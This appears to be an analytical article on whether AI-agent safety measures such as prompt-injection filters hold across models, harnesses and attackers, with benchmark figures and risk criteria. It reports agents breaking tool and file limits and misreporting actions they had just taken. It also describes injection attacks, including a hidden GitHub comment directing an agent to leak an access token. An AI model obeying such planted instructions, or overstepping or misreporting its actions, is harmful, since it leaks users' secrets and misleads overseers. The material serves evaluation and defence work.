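# Distributional robustness of safety measures across populations of AI agents

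## What it means for a safety measure to hold across a population

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as reading mail, running commands, editing files or moving money. Developers add safety measures, such as a filter that screens what the agent reads or a rule that stops it from deleting data without approval. A safety measure is distributionally robust if it works across a whole population of agents and attackers, and keeps working when the mix differs somewhat from the one its developers tested. The term comes from statistics, where a distribution describes how common each case is.

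A company might tune a filter on its email assistant and then install the same filter in front of a coding agent, which has other tools and reads other kinds of text. The filter is a small classifier that scores each incoming text and drops any that score above a threshold. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested a similar change with PIGuard, an open filter whose training data included emails, tables and programming answers, some of them containing attacks. With the threshold set so that only 1% of harmless texts were flagged, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark made of those same three kinds of text. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents with banking, travel, office and chat tools. Its default threshold caught far more of the AgentDojo attacks, but it also flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs,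 including a simple confirmation of a password change, which was enough to stop 59.8% of the tasks.

Liu traced the failure to the form of the training inputs. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short standalone prompts. Liu planted all 62 in product names in the τ-bench benchmark's simulated shop. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had seen in training and 55.8% of those containing an attack it had not seen, so having seen the attack did not help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs, a filter trained on agent-style inputs, showed the opposite pattern, catching 82.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench, but only 37.7% on BIPIA.

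A filter designed specifically for email does no better outside email. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) tested their filter on a set of attacks spanning nine domains and 40 tools. It caught 2.33% of them at the strict threshold. At a looser setting it caught all of them, but it also flagged more than a quarter of a set of harmless texts that looked suspicious.

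Coding agents encounter different harmless text from email agents, as well as different attacks. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on the code-hosting site GitHub for hidden text that addresses AI agents. Two thirds of what they found came from projects coordinating their own agents. Attacks on other people's agents turned up about once in 3.3 million items. When Nakibly and Babo tried keyword matching instead, 116 of the 123 candidates left after cleaning were false alarms, many of them from people discussing such attacks. A filter that learned from email to treat hidden instructions as hostile would mostly be wrong on GitHub.

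### What makes up an agent

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, write an agentic system as S = (M, H, E). M is the model. H is the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions. E is the environment those actions work on, such as a file system, a database or a website. A safety test measures the safety of an agent configuration, which is one particular combination of the three with its tools and permissions fixed. In ordinary performance tests too, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together.

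The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or test runs in which the attacker's goal comes about. Bisconti and colleagues ran simulated office jobs in which a user, after several innocent requests, asked for a dangerous change to a file, and they counted a success only when the file ended up in the unsafe state. They then moved some of the models from their own minimal harness to commercial or self-hosted ones:

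| Model | Minimal harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23.1% | 3.8% (Codex) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 24.4% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.9% | 91.0% (Hermes and OpenClaw) |

GPT-5.3 Codex rarely made the harmless edits in that harness either, so the large drop in its attack success rate is less encouraging than it looks. Its score for doing useful work while avoiding unsafe changes fell from 68.5% to 0.6%. Evaluations should therefore report ordinary usefulness alongside attack success rate.

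The environment and the number of attempts matter as much, so no single success rate describes a model's safety. Citing Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

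Many safety tests question a bare model and treat the answers as evidence about agents built on it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls this assumption scaffold-generalization, where "scaffold" means harness. The paper argues that an agent differs from the bare model in its inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, and that any of these differences could make the inference invalid. It describes its evidence as preliminary and does not settle whether the assumption holds.

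### Prompt injection and point-hardening

Most of the attacks above are prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page, and meant to redirect it. In *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the U.S. AI Safety Institute uses the term "agent hijacking" for prompt injections that lead an agent to take harmful actions. These attacks work because a language model receives its instructions and its data in one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. Nakibly and Babo describe a bug report filed with Google's Gemini CLI project that looked ordinary on the page. Its raw text contained a hidden comment that addressed the project's sorting agent by role and instructed it to copy an access token to a place where it could leak.

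Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks they had found in such items against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded once the researchers stripped out hidden comments of this kind. Stripping comments is an example of point-hardening, which means improving a measure against one specified attack or on one specified agent configuration. It takes little effort and stops every attack that depends on hidden comments, but it doesn't stop instructions in visible text. It would also remove the hidden markers that projects use to coordinate their own agents.

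Point-hardening can also happen unintentionally, when a team builds a measure for one kind of harm and reuses it for another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama-Guard-3, a filter for harmful content, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but 54% of prompt injections from the AgentDojo benchmark, with a false alarm rate of about 10% in both tests.

### Three populations

"Population" can refer to the agents a measure protects. These agents vary in model, harness, tools and surroundings, so the question is whether results from the tested configurations carry over to the rest. The agents do not usually change in response to a new filter, and a developer can list them, at least roughly, and estimate how common each is.

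Attackers form a different population, and they vary in what they want, where they can place text and how much they know. More than half of the GitHub attacks targeted a project's own sorting, review or testing agents, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, which means the attacker had studied the project first. To hold across this population, a measure must work against attacks that were not available to its developers, including adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. The population of attackers can thus depend on the measure itself. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) therefore treats changes in data source and adaptive attacks as separate problems, because testing a filter on unfamiliar data shows how well it handles a new source but little about how well it would withstand an opponent who is trying to beat it.

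The third use of the word covers agents that interact under a shared measure. A hundred purchasing agents may each stay within their spending limits but together drive up a price. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) states, "Individually aligned agents can participate in harmful collective dynamics." The measure must then keep the group's joint outcome safe, and no number of tests on isolated agents can show whether it does. *Institutional AI* (2026) therefore examines which environments make compliance an agent's best response.

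*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) is about general intelligence that might first emerge from many narrower agents working together, so "distributional" in its title means spread over many agents. In "distributional robustness", the word refers to a probability distribution over cases.

### Average risk, worst case and the ground between

Let m be a safety measure and z a case, meaning one agent configuration facing one attacker. A population P assigns each case a weight for how common it is, and the weights add up to one. The loss L(m, z) is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the measure fails in case z. For a filter this can simply be the share of attacks it misses. The average risk is the expected loss when z is drawn from P:

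R(m, P) = E[L(m, z)], with z drawn from P.

Point-hardening picks one case, z₀, and lowers L(m, z₀). At the other extreme, the full worst case is the maximum of L(m, z) over all z, however rare the case that attains it. Distributional robustness lies between them. It takes a collection U of plausible populations, the ambiguity set, and looks at the highest average risk within it:

max over Q in U of R(m, Q).

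This equals the average risk when U contains only P, and the worst-case risk when U contains every possible population, including those that put all their weight on a single case. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes the method as a blend of the probabilistic and worst-case views.

Liu's figures show how much the choice matters. Treat each of the three benchmarks as one case, and suppose, purely for illustration, that BIPIA-like traffic makes up 80% of the population and the two agent benchmarks 10% each. The shares of attacks missed are then:

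| Criterion | PIGuard | Horizon-Labs |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA alone | 4.9% | 62.3% |
| Average over the assumed mix | 18.4% | 51.6% |
| Worst mix in which no share more than doubles | 32.0% | 62.3% |
| Worst single benchmark | 97.9% | 62.3% |

PIGuard looks better on every line except the last. The ranking reverses if the ambiguity set allows shares to grow a little more than fourfold. These calculations leave out false alarms, and Liu set a new threshold for each benchmark, which would not be possible for a deployed filter.

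The full worst-case criterion also fails to distinguish good filters from bad ones when each attack text is treated as a separate case, because the maximum loss is then 1 for any filter that misses even one. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) reports a related criticism from engineering that worst-case design ignores how unlikely it is for many independent things to go wrong at once. Two less extreme criteria are worst-group risk, which is the failure rate in the group where the measure does worst, and the tail average, which is the mean loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases.

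The worst-case half of the idea comes from robust optimisation, the search for decisions that still work under the worst parameter values in a given set, and from robust control, the design of systems that keep working when their parameters vary. The same problem arises in machine learning with adversarial examples, such as images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them.

### Why a finite test sample is the basic difficulty

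Nobody knows P, so a developer computes the average loss on a finite list of test cases. Even if the cases are independent draws from P, they can miss rare failures. The Decoder reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5, a successor to Opus 4.6, succeeded in any of Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but an agent that fails in 1% of scenarios would still pass 129 independent ones about 27% of the time. Selection makes the problem worse, because a team that compares many measures on one sample and keeps the best will tend to keep one that was partly lucky, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

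Test cases are rarely independent draws. They come in batches from a few sources, and a filter can learn to recognise the source. Fomin assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, several of which were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so identifying one of those datasets was enough to classify its prompts. The usual procedure, which trains on part of each dataset and tests on the rest, gave one model an AUC of 0.996 (the probability that the detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless text). When Fomin held out a whole dataset at a time, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. For measuring how well a detector transfers to new sources, the effective size of such a sample is closer to 18 than to 105,000.

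*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports a shortcut of this sort in monitors that read a model's internal activity. Seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the texts were enough to reach an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test, without any access to the model. The monitors scored near 1.00, but in applications included in their training data, they typically flagged 80% of conversations that contained no injection but matched an attacked conversation at the same point. Held-out data from the same source could not reveal this problem because the shortcut worked there too.

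A classifier can also perform worse on later attacks. Hashmi and colleagues trained one to predict which attacks in a public contest would trigger a tool call. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.527 on a random split. The score was only 0.077 when they trained the classifier on the contest's first phase and tested it on the second.

Instead of relying on the sample alone, a developer can require a safety measure to perform well on every population close to it. These populations form an ambiguity set. The developer must judge how close they should be, because the sample alone cannot determine this. Reweighting the sampled cases protects against a change in their proportions, but not against kinds of agent that are missing from the sample.

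## Describing the population and choosing which risk to limit

To protect a whole population of agents, a developer first has to list the ways the agents differ, estimate how common each variant is, and set some variants aside for testing. The developer must also choose which risk to limit, because a measure can lower the average failure rate and still leave the rate high for some agents.

### Listing what varies

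Most of the list comes from the parts of an agent configuration, which are the model, harness, tools, permissions and environment, but the list should also include the task. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited agents in eight fields of work and found that their weak points differed by field. Finance and office agents tended to open records outside their remit, while shopping agents more often leaked information to other agents on the same job. Whether an agent works alone also matters. On a scale where 1 means no violations, single agents scored 0.91 for keeping to their permitted tools, and teams scored 0.64.

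Each entry needs enough detail to separate cases with different risks. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that resetting a database is routine in a development project and catastrophic in a live one, so "coding project" is too coarse a description of an environment. Versions of the same harness can differ as much as harnesses from different makers. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in six web-browsing harnesses, including two successive versions of Skyvern. Prompt injections succeeded 8.0% of the time on version 1.0 and 39.8% of the time on version 2.0, even though version 2.0 was the best of the six at completing tasks. An entry that lists only "Skyvern" would not distinguish the two versions.

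Permissions are easy to overlook because a benchmark usually fixes them. *HarnessSafe* (2026) ran its 328 cases with each harness at the most permissive setting it supports, with no person approving steps. Those results may not carry over to an office where staff confirm every payment.

A full list of combinations soon becomes too long to test. Four models, three harnesses, five sets of tools, three levels of permission, eight kinds of task and two environments make 2,880 combinations. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) planned 384 runs for each configuration tested, and at that rate the full list would take about 1.1 million runs. It makes sense to start with the combinations that occur in practice, then add tests until every model has run in every harness at least once.

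Crossing models with harnesses in this way also makes the results easier to interpret. The comparison in *HarnessSafe* includes Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol (4.0% attack success rate), Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.3%), and Hermes with Kimi K3 (10.8%). These figures can help someone choose among the three packages, but since both the model and the harness change, we can't tell from them which one accounts for the differences in attack success.

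### Weighting the list and holding part of it back

Deployment records show how common each configuration is, but its share depends on what the developer counts. Suppose a company runs 900 email assistants that each handle 10 tasks a day and 100 coding agents that each handle 300. The email assistants make up 90% of the agents but 23% of the tasks. For prompt injection, it might be better to count the outside texts that each agent reads, because each text gives an attacker an opportunity.

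Some agents can also do more damage than others. It seems clearer to account for this in the loss, by multiplying the probability of failure by the resulting damage, and to use the weights only for frequency. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a high figure reflects a common problem or a severe one.

Benchmarks have weights too, even if nobody chose them with a deployment in mind. Bai and colleagues spread their cases almost evenly over six phases of an agent's working life, from first setup to recovery after an incident. This keeps one type of attack from dominating the results, but it also gives setup about as much weight as reading mail and web pages, which an installed agent presumably does far more often. Attacks succeeded most often during setup on all three harnesses, so a developer whose agents rarely change their settings might see a lower average. The results also cover six models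 on one harness and four on each of the other two. A plain average over these 14 configurations would give the first harness 43% of the weight only because two models ran nowhere else.

The main reason to hold some values back is that records don't cover configurations that do not exist yet. The developer should hold back whole values, such as one model or one harness, because a random tenth of the runs would contain the same models and harnesses as the rest. Fomin's tests of injection filters similarly left an entire dataset out of training, and scores fell. The newest model or harness version is a good candidate to hold back, since the population will probably shift toward newer versions. Once the developer has adjusted the measure in response to the result on a held-back value, that value is no longer a fair test.

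### Why each configuration needs its own test

Testing would take much less work if a harness had the same effect on every model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether it does, using six leading models, four safety benchmarks and 60,112 scored evaluations. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, the handling of safe and unsafe requests, and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. Each model answered the questions directly and in three harnesses. A ReAct harness let the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, and a multi-agent harness had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. A map-reduce harness split the question into parts, had the model answer each separately, and merged the answers.

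Pooled over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe. The figure was 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The fall of 7.3 points under map-reduce has a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 8.1 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. Individual models did not follow the pooled figure closely:

| Model | All benchmarks, direct | Change under map-reduce | Sycophancy benchmark, direct | Change under map-reduce |
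|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | 49.0% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | 34.6% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | 42.5% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | 32.2% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +0.9 | 11.0% | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 | no data | no data |

On the sycophancy items, the pooled score rose by 0.4 points. Opus's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama's rose by 18.8 on the same questions, so the pooled change describes neither model. A developer who tested Llama and then installed Opus in the same harness would have expected the score to improve, but it would have fallen sharply.

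The form of the question also affected safety scores. Gringras gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. The least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 in the multiple-choice version but Opus in the open-ended one. A program read the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge graded the open-ended ones, so these differences reflect the scoring method as well as the models' behaviour.

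This complicates the map-reduce result, because that harness changed the form of the question. In a sample of 150 runs, answer options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step but in at most five of the inputs to any one of the workers that answered the parts. When Gringras gave the options back to the workers, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost on truthfulness and bias, while Llama recovered nothing. Much of the fall therefore seems to come from the harness dropping the answer options. That matters to anyone who uses such a harness on multiple-choice questions, but the fall is weaker evidence about agents that never see such questions.

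Gringras also reports that harness type explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. A harness can matter and still explain this little, because each evaluation has a yes-or-no outcome and most of the variation in such data lies between individual questions. A rough calculation from the four pooled rates gives about 0.4%, so a figure this small is expected even when one of the four harnesses scores 7.3 points lower. The figure also averages over models, so opposite changes, such as those of Opus and Llama, can cancel out. Gringras concludes that safety needs testing in each specific configuration, and the table is stronger evidence for this than the small share of variation is against it.

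### Four criteria and what speaks for each

Once there is a failure rate for each case, the developer needs a way to combine them. For a finite list of cases with weights p_z and losses L_z, the average risk is

R = Σ p_z L_z.

The average risk predicts how many failures to expect. At an average risk of 2%, a million attacked tasks will produce about 20,000 failures. An operator who bears all the losses and trusts the weights has good reason to minimise this average. But a group with 1% of the weight can fail every time and add only one percentage point to it.

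Worst-group risk ignores how common the groups are. The developer divides the cases into groups, computes the average loss R_g within each group g, and takes the largest:

R_worst = max over g of R_g.

This makes sense if every customer is entitled to the same minimum protection, or if the weights are little more than guesses. It also makes sense if attackers can choose their targets, since they will go wherever the measure is weakest.

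The result depends heavily on how the developer draws the groups. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four models in five harnesses as customer-service agents at a simulated bank, counting both forbidden actions and wrongful refusals as errors. When the runs are grouped by harness, the worst error rate is 12.7%. When the same runs are grouped by bank rule, the error rate is about 32% in cases involving the right to withdraw from a loan, mainly because the models miscounted days. The worst pairing of rule and harness reached 40%. Finer groups reveal more, but each contains fewer runs, so the highest error rate will tend to come from a group that did badly by chance. Each group needs enough runs for a useful confidence bound.

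When one group is hard for every available option, that group's failure rate does little to help the developer choose among the options. The developer can instead compare each option with the best one available for the same group and limit the largest shortfall across groups.

The tail average, also known as conditional value at risk or CVaR, lies between the average and the maximum. To compute it for a worst fraction α of the population, the developer sorts the cases from highest loss to lowest, goes down the list until the weights add up to α, counts only part of the last case if necessary, and averages. An equivalent definition is

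T_α = max of Σ q_z L_z over all populations Q with q_z ≤ p_z/α for every z.

With α = 0.5, no case may receive more than twice its usual weight, a limit that was one of the criteria in the earlier comparison of PIGuard and Horizon-Labs. The tail average equals the average risk when α = 1, and the worst-case risk when α is no larger than the worst case's usual weight. The tail average needs no predefined groups, and a single unlucky result affects it less than it affects the maximum. However, someone has to choose α, and the worst fraction may mix agents that have nothing in common, which makes the figure hard to explain to the people who run those agents.

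The tail average is thus already a worst case over an ambiguity set, one that limits how much each share can grow. A developer can also limit the total weight that moves:

U_δ = all populations Q with ½ Σ |q_z − p_z| ≤ δ.

The factor of one half is there because weight that leaves one case arrives at another and would otherwise count twice. The most harmful population in this set takes weight δ from the cases with the lowest loss and gives it to the case with the highest. If the lowest-loss case has a weight of at least δ, the resulting risk is

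R + δ (L_max − L_min).

This criterion uses the weights but allows for some error in them. The developer can use deployment records to help choose δ. If the mix of configurations typically shifts by 8 percentage points from one quarter to the next, a δ below 0.08 would be too small to cover an ordinary quarter's shift. Reweighting cannot cover a harness missing from the list, so the developer can also add an unknown case with a weight of zero and the maximum loss of 1.

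Since attackers adapt to a measure and configurations usually don't, the two may call for different criteria in the same calculation. Let c stand for a configuration and a for an attack. The developer can average over configurations, assume the worst attack on each, and limit

Σ p_c · max over a of L(m, c, a),

where p_c is the weight of configuration c. If attackers can also pick which agents to target, the maximum should run over configurations as well. A developer can train a measure on any of these criteria, or use them, as in the next example, to compare finished options.

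### Choosing between two models on three harnesses

Bai and colleagues gave agents 128 jobs in simulated workplaces. Each job arrived in three messages from the agent's owner and involved material containing an attack, such as a setup guide, an email or a log. In one job, the agent had to configure a document search and summarise three policies, but the settings file contained instructions to store an access token in plain text and share the index with the whole workspace. A safe agent would write the summary and refuse both settings. An AI judge used the record of tool calls and changed files to decide whether the attacker's goal had been achieved, and it agreed with automatic checks in 89.7% of 360 sampled runs.

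The study covered 14 configurations, whose attack success rates ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%. Four models ran on all three harnesses, OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes:

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

MiniMax M3 did better than Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on every harness, so no weighting of the harnesses could rank either of them above it. GLM-5.2 is harder to rank. On Nanobot, attacks succeeded against it less than half as often as against MiniMax M3, but they succeeded against it more than four times as often on OpenClaw as on Nanobot. In one case it released newly changed credentials on OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request on Nanobot.

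Let o, n and h be the shares of OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes in actual use. GLM-5.2 has the lower average risk when

14.2 n > 23.5 o + 9.0 h,

where each number is the gap between the two models on that harness. If OpenClaw and Hermes split the remaining use equally, Nanobot must account for more than about 53%. The threshold rises to 62% if all other use is on OpenClaw and falls to 39% if it is all on Hermes. A developer therefore doesn't need exact weights, only enough information to tell which side of the line they fall on.

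The 53% threshold is uncertain because MiniMax M3's rate on Nanobot varied across repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. If the true rate were 4.2 points lower, the threshold would be 62%. So if Nanobot made up 55% of use, these tests could not show which model is safer.

For a developer with no usage records, equal weights are a natural starting point. The criteria then give:

| Criterion | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax M3 |
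|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 30.4% | 24.3% |
| Worst mix after 20% of the weight moves | 38.8% | 27.5% |
| Tail average, worst half | 44.4% | 29.7% |
| Worst harness | 54.7% | 31.2% |

In the second row, the 20% moves from each model's best harness to its worst. Both models do worst on OpenClaw, but a shift toward it worsens GLM-5.2's result much more. MiniMax M3 does better in every row, and its lead grows from 6 points to more than 23 as the criterion becomes more cautious. If the 20% can instead go to an unknown harness on which every attack succeeds, the results are 47.8% for GLM-5.2 and 41.3% for MiniMax M3. The gap is smaller here because both models have the same attack success rate on the unknown harness.

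The developer may be able to use different models on different harnesses. Running GLM-5.2 on Nanobot and MiniMax M3 on the other two harnesses would bring the average down to 19.5% without raising the maximum above 31.2%. It would also make the Nanobot agents more useful, since GLM-5.2 completed 92.9% of the owners' tasks there and MiniMax M3 completed 82.7%. The developer can identify this option only because both models ran on all three harnesses. However, the developer would have to maintain two models and make sure each harness runs the right one.

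The same numbers show what can go wrong on a harness that was missing from the tests. Suppose a developer tests the two models on two harnesses, picks the one with the lower average, and then installs it on the third:

| Tested on | Model chosen | Average in tests | Rate on the third harness | Rate of the other model there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanobot and Hermes | GLM-5.2 | 18.2% | 54.7% (OpenClaw) | 31.2% |
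| OpenClaw and Hermes | MiniMax M3 | 23.0% | 26.8% (Nanobot) | 12.6% |
| OpenClaw and Nanobot | MiniMax M3 | 29.0% | 14.8% (Hermes) | 23.8% |

Two of the three choices turn out wrong. In the first row, the developer would have expected attacks to succeed about 18% of the time, but they would have succeeded three times as often. Three harnesses are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the example shows why a good average over tested harnesses is weak evidence about a new harness.

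These figures describe each agent as a whole, and the harnesses differed in their system prompts, tools and handling of memory. OpenClaw also ran at its lowest reasoning setting, while the other controls stayed at the providers' defaults. That setting may explain some of OpenClaw's poor results, and a developer who plans to use a higher one should repeat the test.

### Why studies disagree about the harness

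Gringras found that two of three harnesses made almost no difference on average, whereas Bai and colleagues found that changing the harness could more than quadruple a model's attack success rate. The most obvious reason is that Gringras scored answers to questions and Bai and colleagues scored actions taken with tools. When an agent only answers questions, a harness can rearrange the question or obtain a second opinion, but it can influence little else. Gringras's ReAct harness offered a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, but the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs. When an agent acts, the harness also determines which tools the agent can use, what information the model gets about a text's source, and what stays in memory afterwards.

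The two studies disagree partly because they use different statistics. When the rough variance calculation is applied to the four models that Bai and colleagues ran on all three harnesses, the harness accounts for about 3% of the variation in outcomes and the model for about 12%. The harness's share is still several times the 0.5% that Gringras reports, but the two results are closer than a comparison of "0.5%" with "fourfold" suggests.

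Harness effects can be small even when a study scores actions. Huyut scored the actions of the banking agents and found that the five harnesses differed by only 4.8 points when averaged over models. For one model, the share of correctly handled cases ranged from 82.1% to 93.6% across harnesses. It was the most compliant of the four models when a second copy of it reviewed its actions, and the least compliant when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its prompt. For another model, the harness made no detectable difference. The evidence that harness effects vary by model is only suggestive, because the test fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07). Huyut also notes that Hu and colleagues, who scored the actions of coding agents, found nearly identical rates of harmful violations under three agent frameworks.

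How different the harnesses are probably matters, and so does whether anyone is attacking. Huyut changed a few components at a time, kept the bank's tools the same, and simulated customers who were at worst impatient. Bai and colleagues tested complete products and put an attack in every job. Wu and colleagues also tested complete products under attack and too found large differences. GPT-4o resisted 83.8% of attacks in a harness called Agent-E and 42.9% in Skyvern 2.0. The harness, the model and the combination of the two all had statistically significant effects.

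The coding result from Hu and colleagues fits this account less well, because some of their tasks contained hidden attacks. One possible explanation is that the tasks were hard for every model. Even the best of the 13 models they tested took harmful actions in more than 54% of runs, which leaves a harness less room to increase harm. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, is consistent with this explanation. Weaker models caused harm in most harnesses, while for stronger models the same task might lead to harm in one harness and not in another. If that pattern holds more widely, better models will still need to be tested in each configuration.

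### What the harness audit adds

The audit by Liu and colleagues, from May 2026, is useful because it ran the same models in a shared harness, OpenClaw, and in the harnesses their makers sell. It covered 210 tasks with explicit limits on tools, files and the sharing of information. The test system logged every tool call, file access and message out of the agents' reach, and then checked the logs against rules that the agents had not seen. The table gives the average score for keeping within the limits, where 1 means no violations:

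| Model | OpenClaw | Maker's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.43 (Claude Code) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.53 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.34 (Codex) |

GPT-5.4 kept within the limits better than either Claude model on OpenClaw, but worse than both when each model ran in its maker's own harness. A buyer who chose between Codex and Claude Code based on the OpenClaw comparison would have picked the less compliant product. All three models completed more of their tasks in their makers' harnesses, but compliance improved for the two Claude models and worsened for GPT-5.4.

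Liu and colleagues attribute the decline in Codex to GPT-5.4 taking many more actions there, and violations rose with the number of actions across the audit. If errors are independent, an agent that breaks a rule in 1% of its actions will break at least one in about 10% of ten-action tasks and 63% of hundred-action tasks. Two harnesses with the same violation rate per action can therefore have very different rates per task. A developer should define the loss and the weights in the same unit, which is probably the task for someone who hands over whole jobs.

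The audit is also relevant to what evidence a test should use, because an agent can return a correct answer after opening files it had no permission to read. Conversations can also mislead. In 26% of the 287 runs with a violation in Huyut's bank, two AI judges agreed that the agent's message denied the action it had just taken. Typically, the agent cancelled a loan after the deadline and then told the customer it couldn't. The customer's scripted follow-up assumed a refusal and may have encouraged these denials, so the exact share is uncertain. A test based only on the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal in each of these cases.

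Finally, a test should separate an agent that resists an attack from one that lacks the ability to carry it out. Wu and colleagues paired every attack with a harmless task that needed the same steps, and left out attacks where the agent failed at both. By this measure, Agent-E resisted 79.8% of attacks and Skyvern 2.0 resisted 58.0%. But Agent-E showed that it could handle only 61.3% of the tasks, compared with 85.3% for Skyvern 2.0, so the two rates cover different sets of tasks. A developer estimating today's risk can reasonably count lack of ability as protection, because the attack still fails. The next model upgrade may remove that protection, which is a reason to record the two kinds of failed attack separately.

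## Weighing broad protection against hardening for one attack

A measure that works against many attacks often does somewhat worse against the most common one than a measure built for that attack alone. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the other attacks occur. Take an invented example with two measures, P and Q (the letters stand for measures here, not populations). P fails on 1% of attack A and 40% of attack B, while Q fails on 6% of A and 8% of B. If b is the share of attacks that are of type B, the average failure rates in percent are

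P: 1 + 39b  and  Q: 6 + 2b.

They are equal when b = 5/37, or about 13.5%.

| Share of attack B | P fails | Q fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| 13.5% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 20.5% | 7.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 8.0% |

If B makes up 5% of attacks today, P has about half the failures of Q. But attackers who find out that P is in use have a good reason to switch to B, and if they all do, P fails five times as often as Q. With these numbers, P is the better choice only if the chance of a complete switch is below about 9%.

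The example assumes that Q's broader protection makes it five points worse against attack A. Most of the evidence on whether broad protection has to involve such a trade-off comes from image classifiers, which researchers have trained against several kinds of attack at once since about 2019.

### Why one classifier may not resist two attacks

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one image classifier f can resist several types of adversarial example at once. Each type of attack has a set S of permitted changes to an image, and R(f; S) is the probability that some change in S makes f mislabel a random image. For n types of attack, they define two risks:

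R_avg = (1/n) Σ R(f; S_i)  and  R_max = R(f; S_1 ∪ … ∪ S_n).

The average risk gives each attack type equal weight, as if all were equally common. The maximum risk counts only the most damaging type for each image, as if the attacker had chosen it, so it is never lower than the average risk. It has the same form as the earlier criterion that averages over agent configurations using the worst attack on each, but it averages over images instead.

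Two types of attack are mutually exclusive perturbations if no classifier does better than guessing on average against the pair. Tramèr and Boneh proved that such pairs exist, using a task with two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p₀ and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, which are random numbers with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η = α/√d for some constant α. One attacker uses ℓ∞ noise, which can change every feature by up to 2η. The other uses ℓ1 noise, which limits the total size of the changes to 2 but allows them all to be made to one feature.

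Suppose p₀ = 0.95, d = 400 and α = 2, so that η = 0.1. Two simple classifiers then each resist one attack and fail almost completely against the other. The first uses only the strong feature and is right 95% of the time. ℓ∞ noise can't affect it, because a change of 0.2 doesn't turn 1 into −1, but ℓ1 noise flips the feature and reduces accuracy to zero. The second adds up the weak features and is right 97.7% of the time. ℓ1 noise barely lowers its accuracy, because it moves the sum by only 2, and the sum's average distance from zero is 40. ℓ∞ noise moves the sum by 80 and reduces accuracy to 2.3%.

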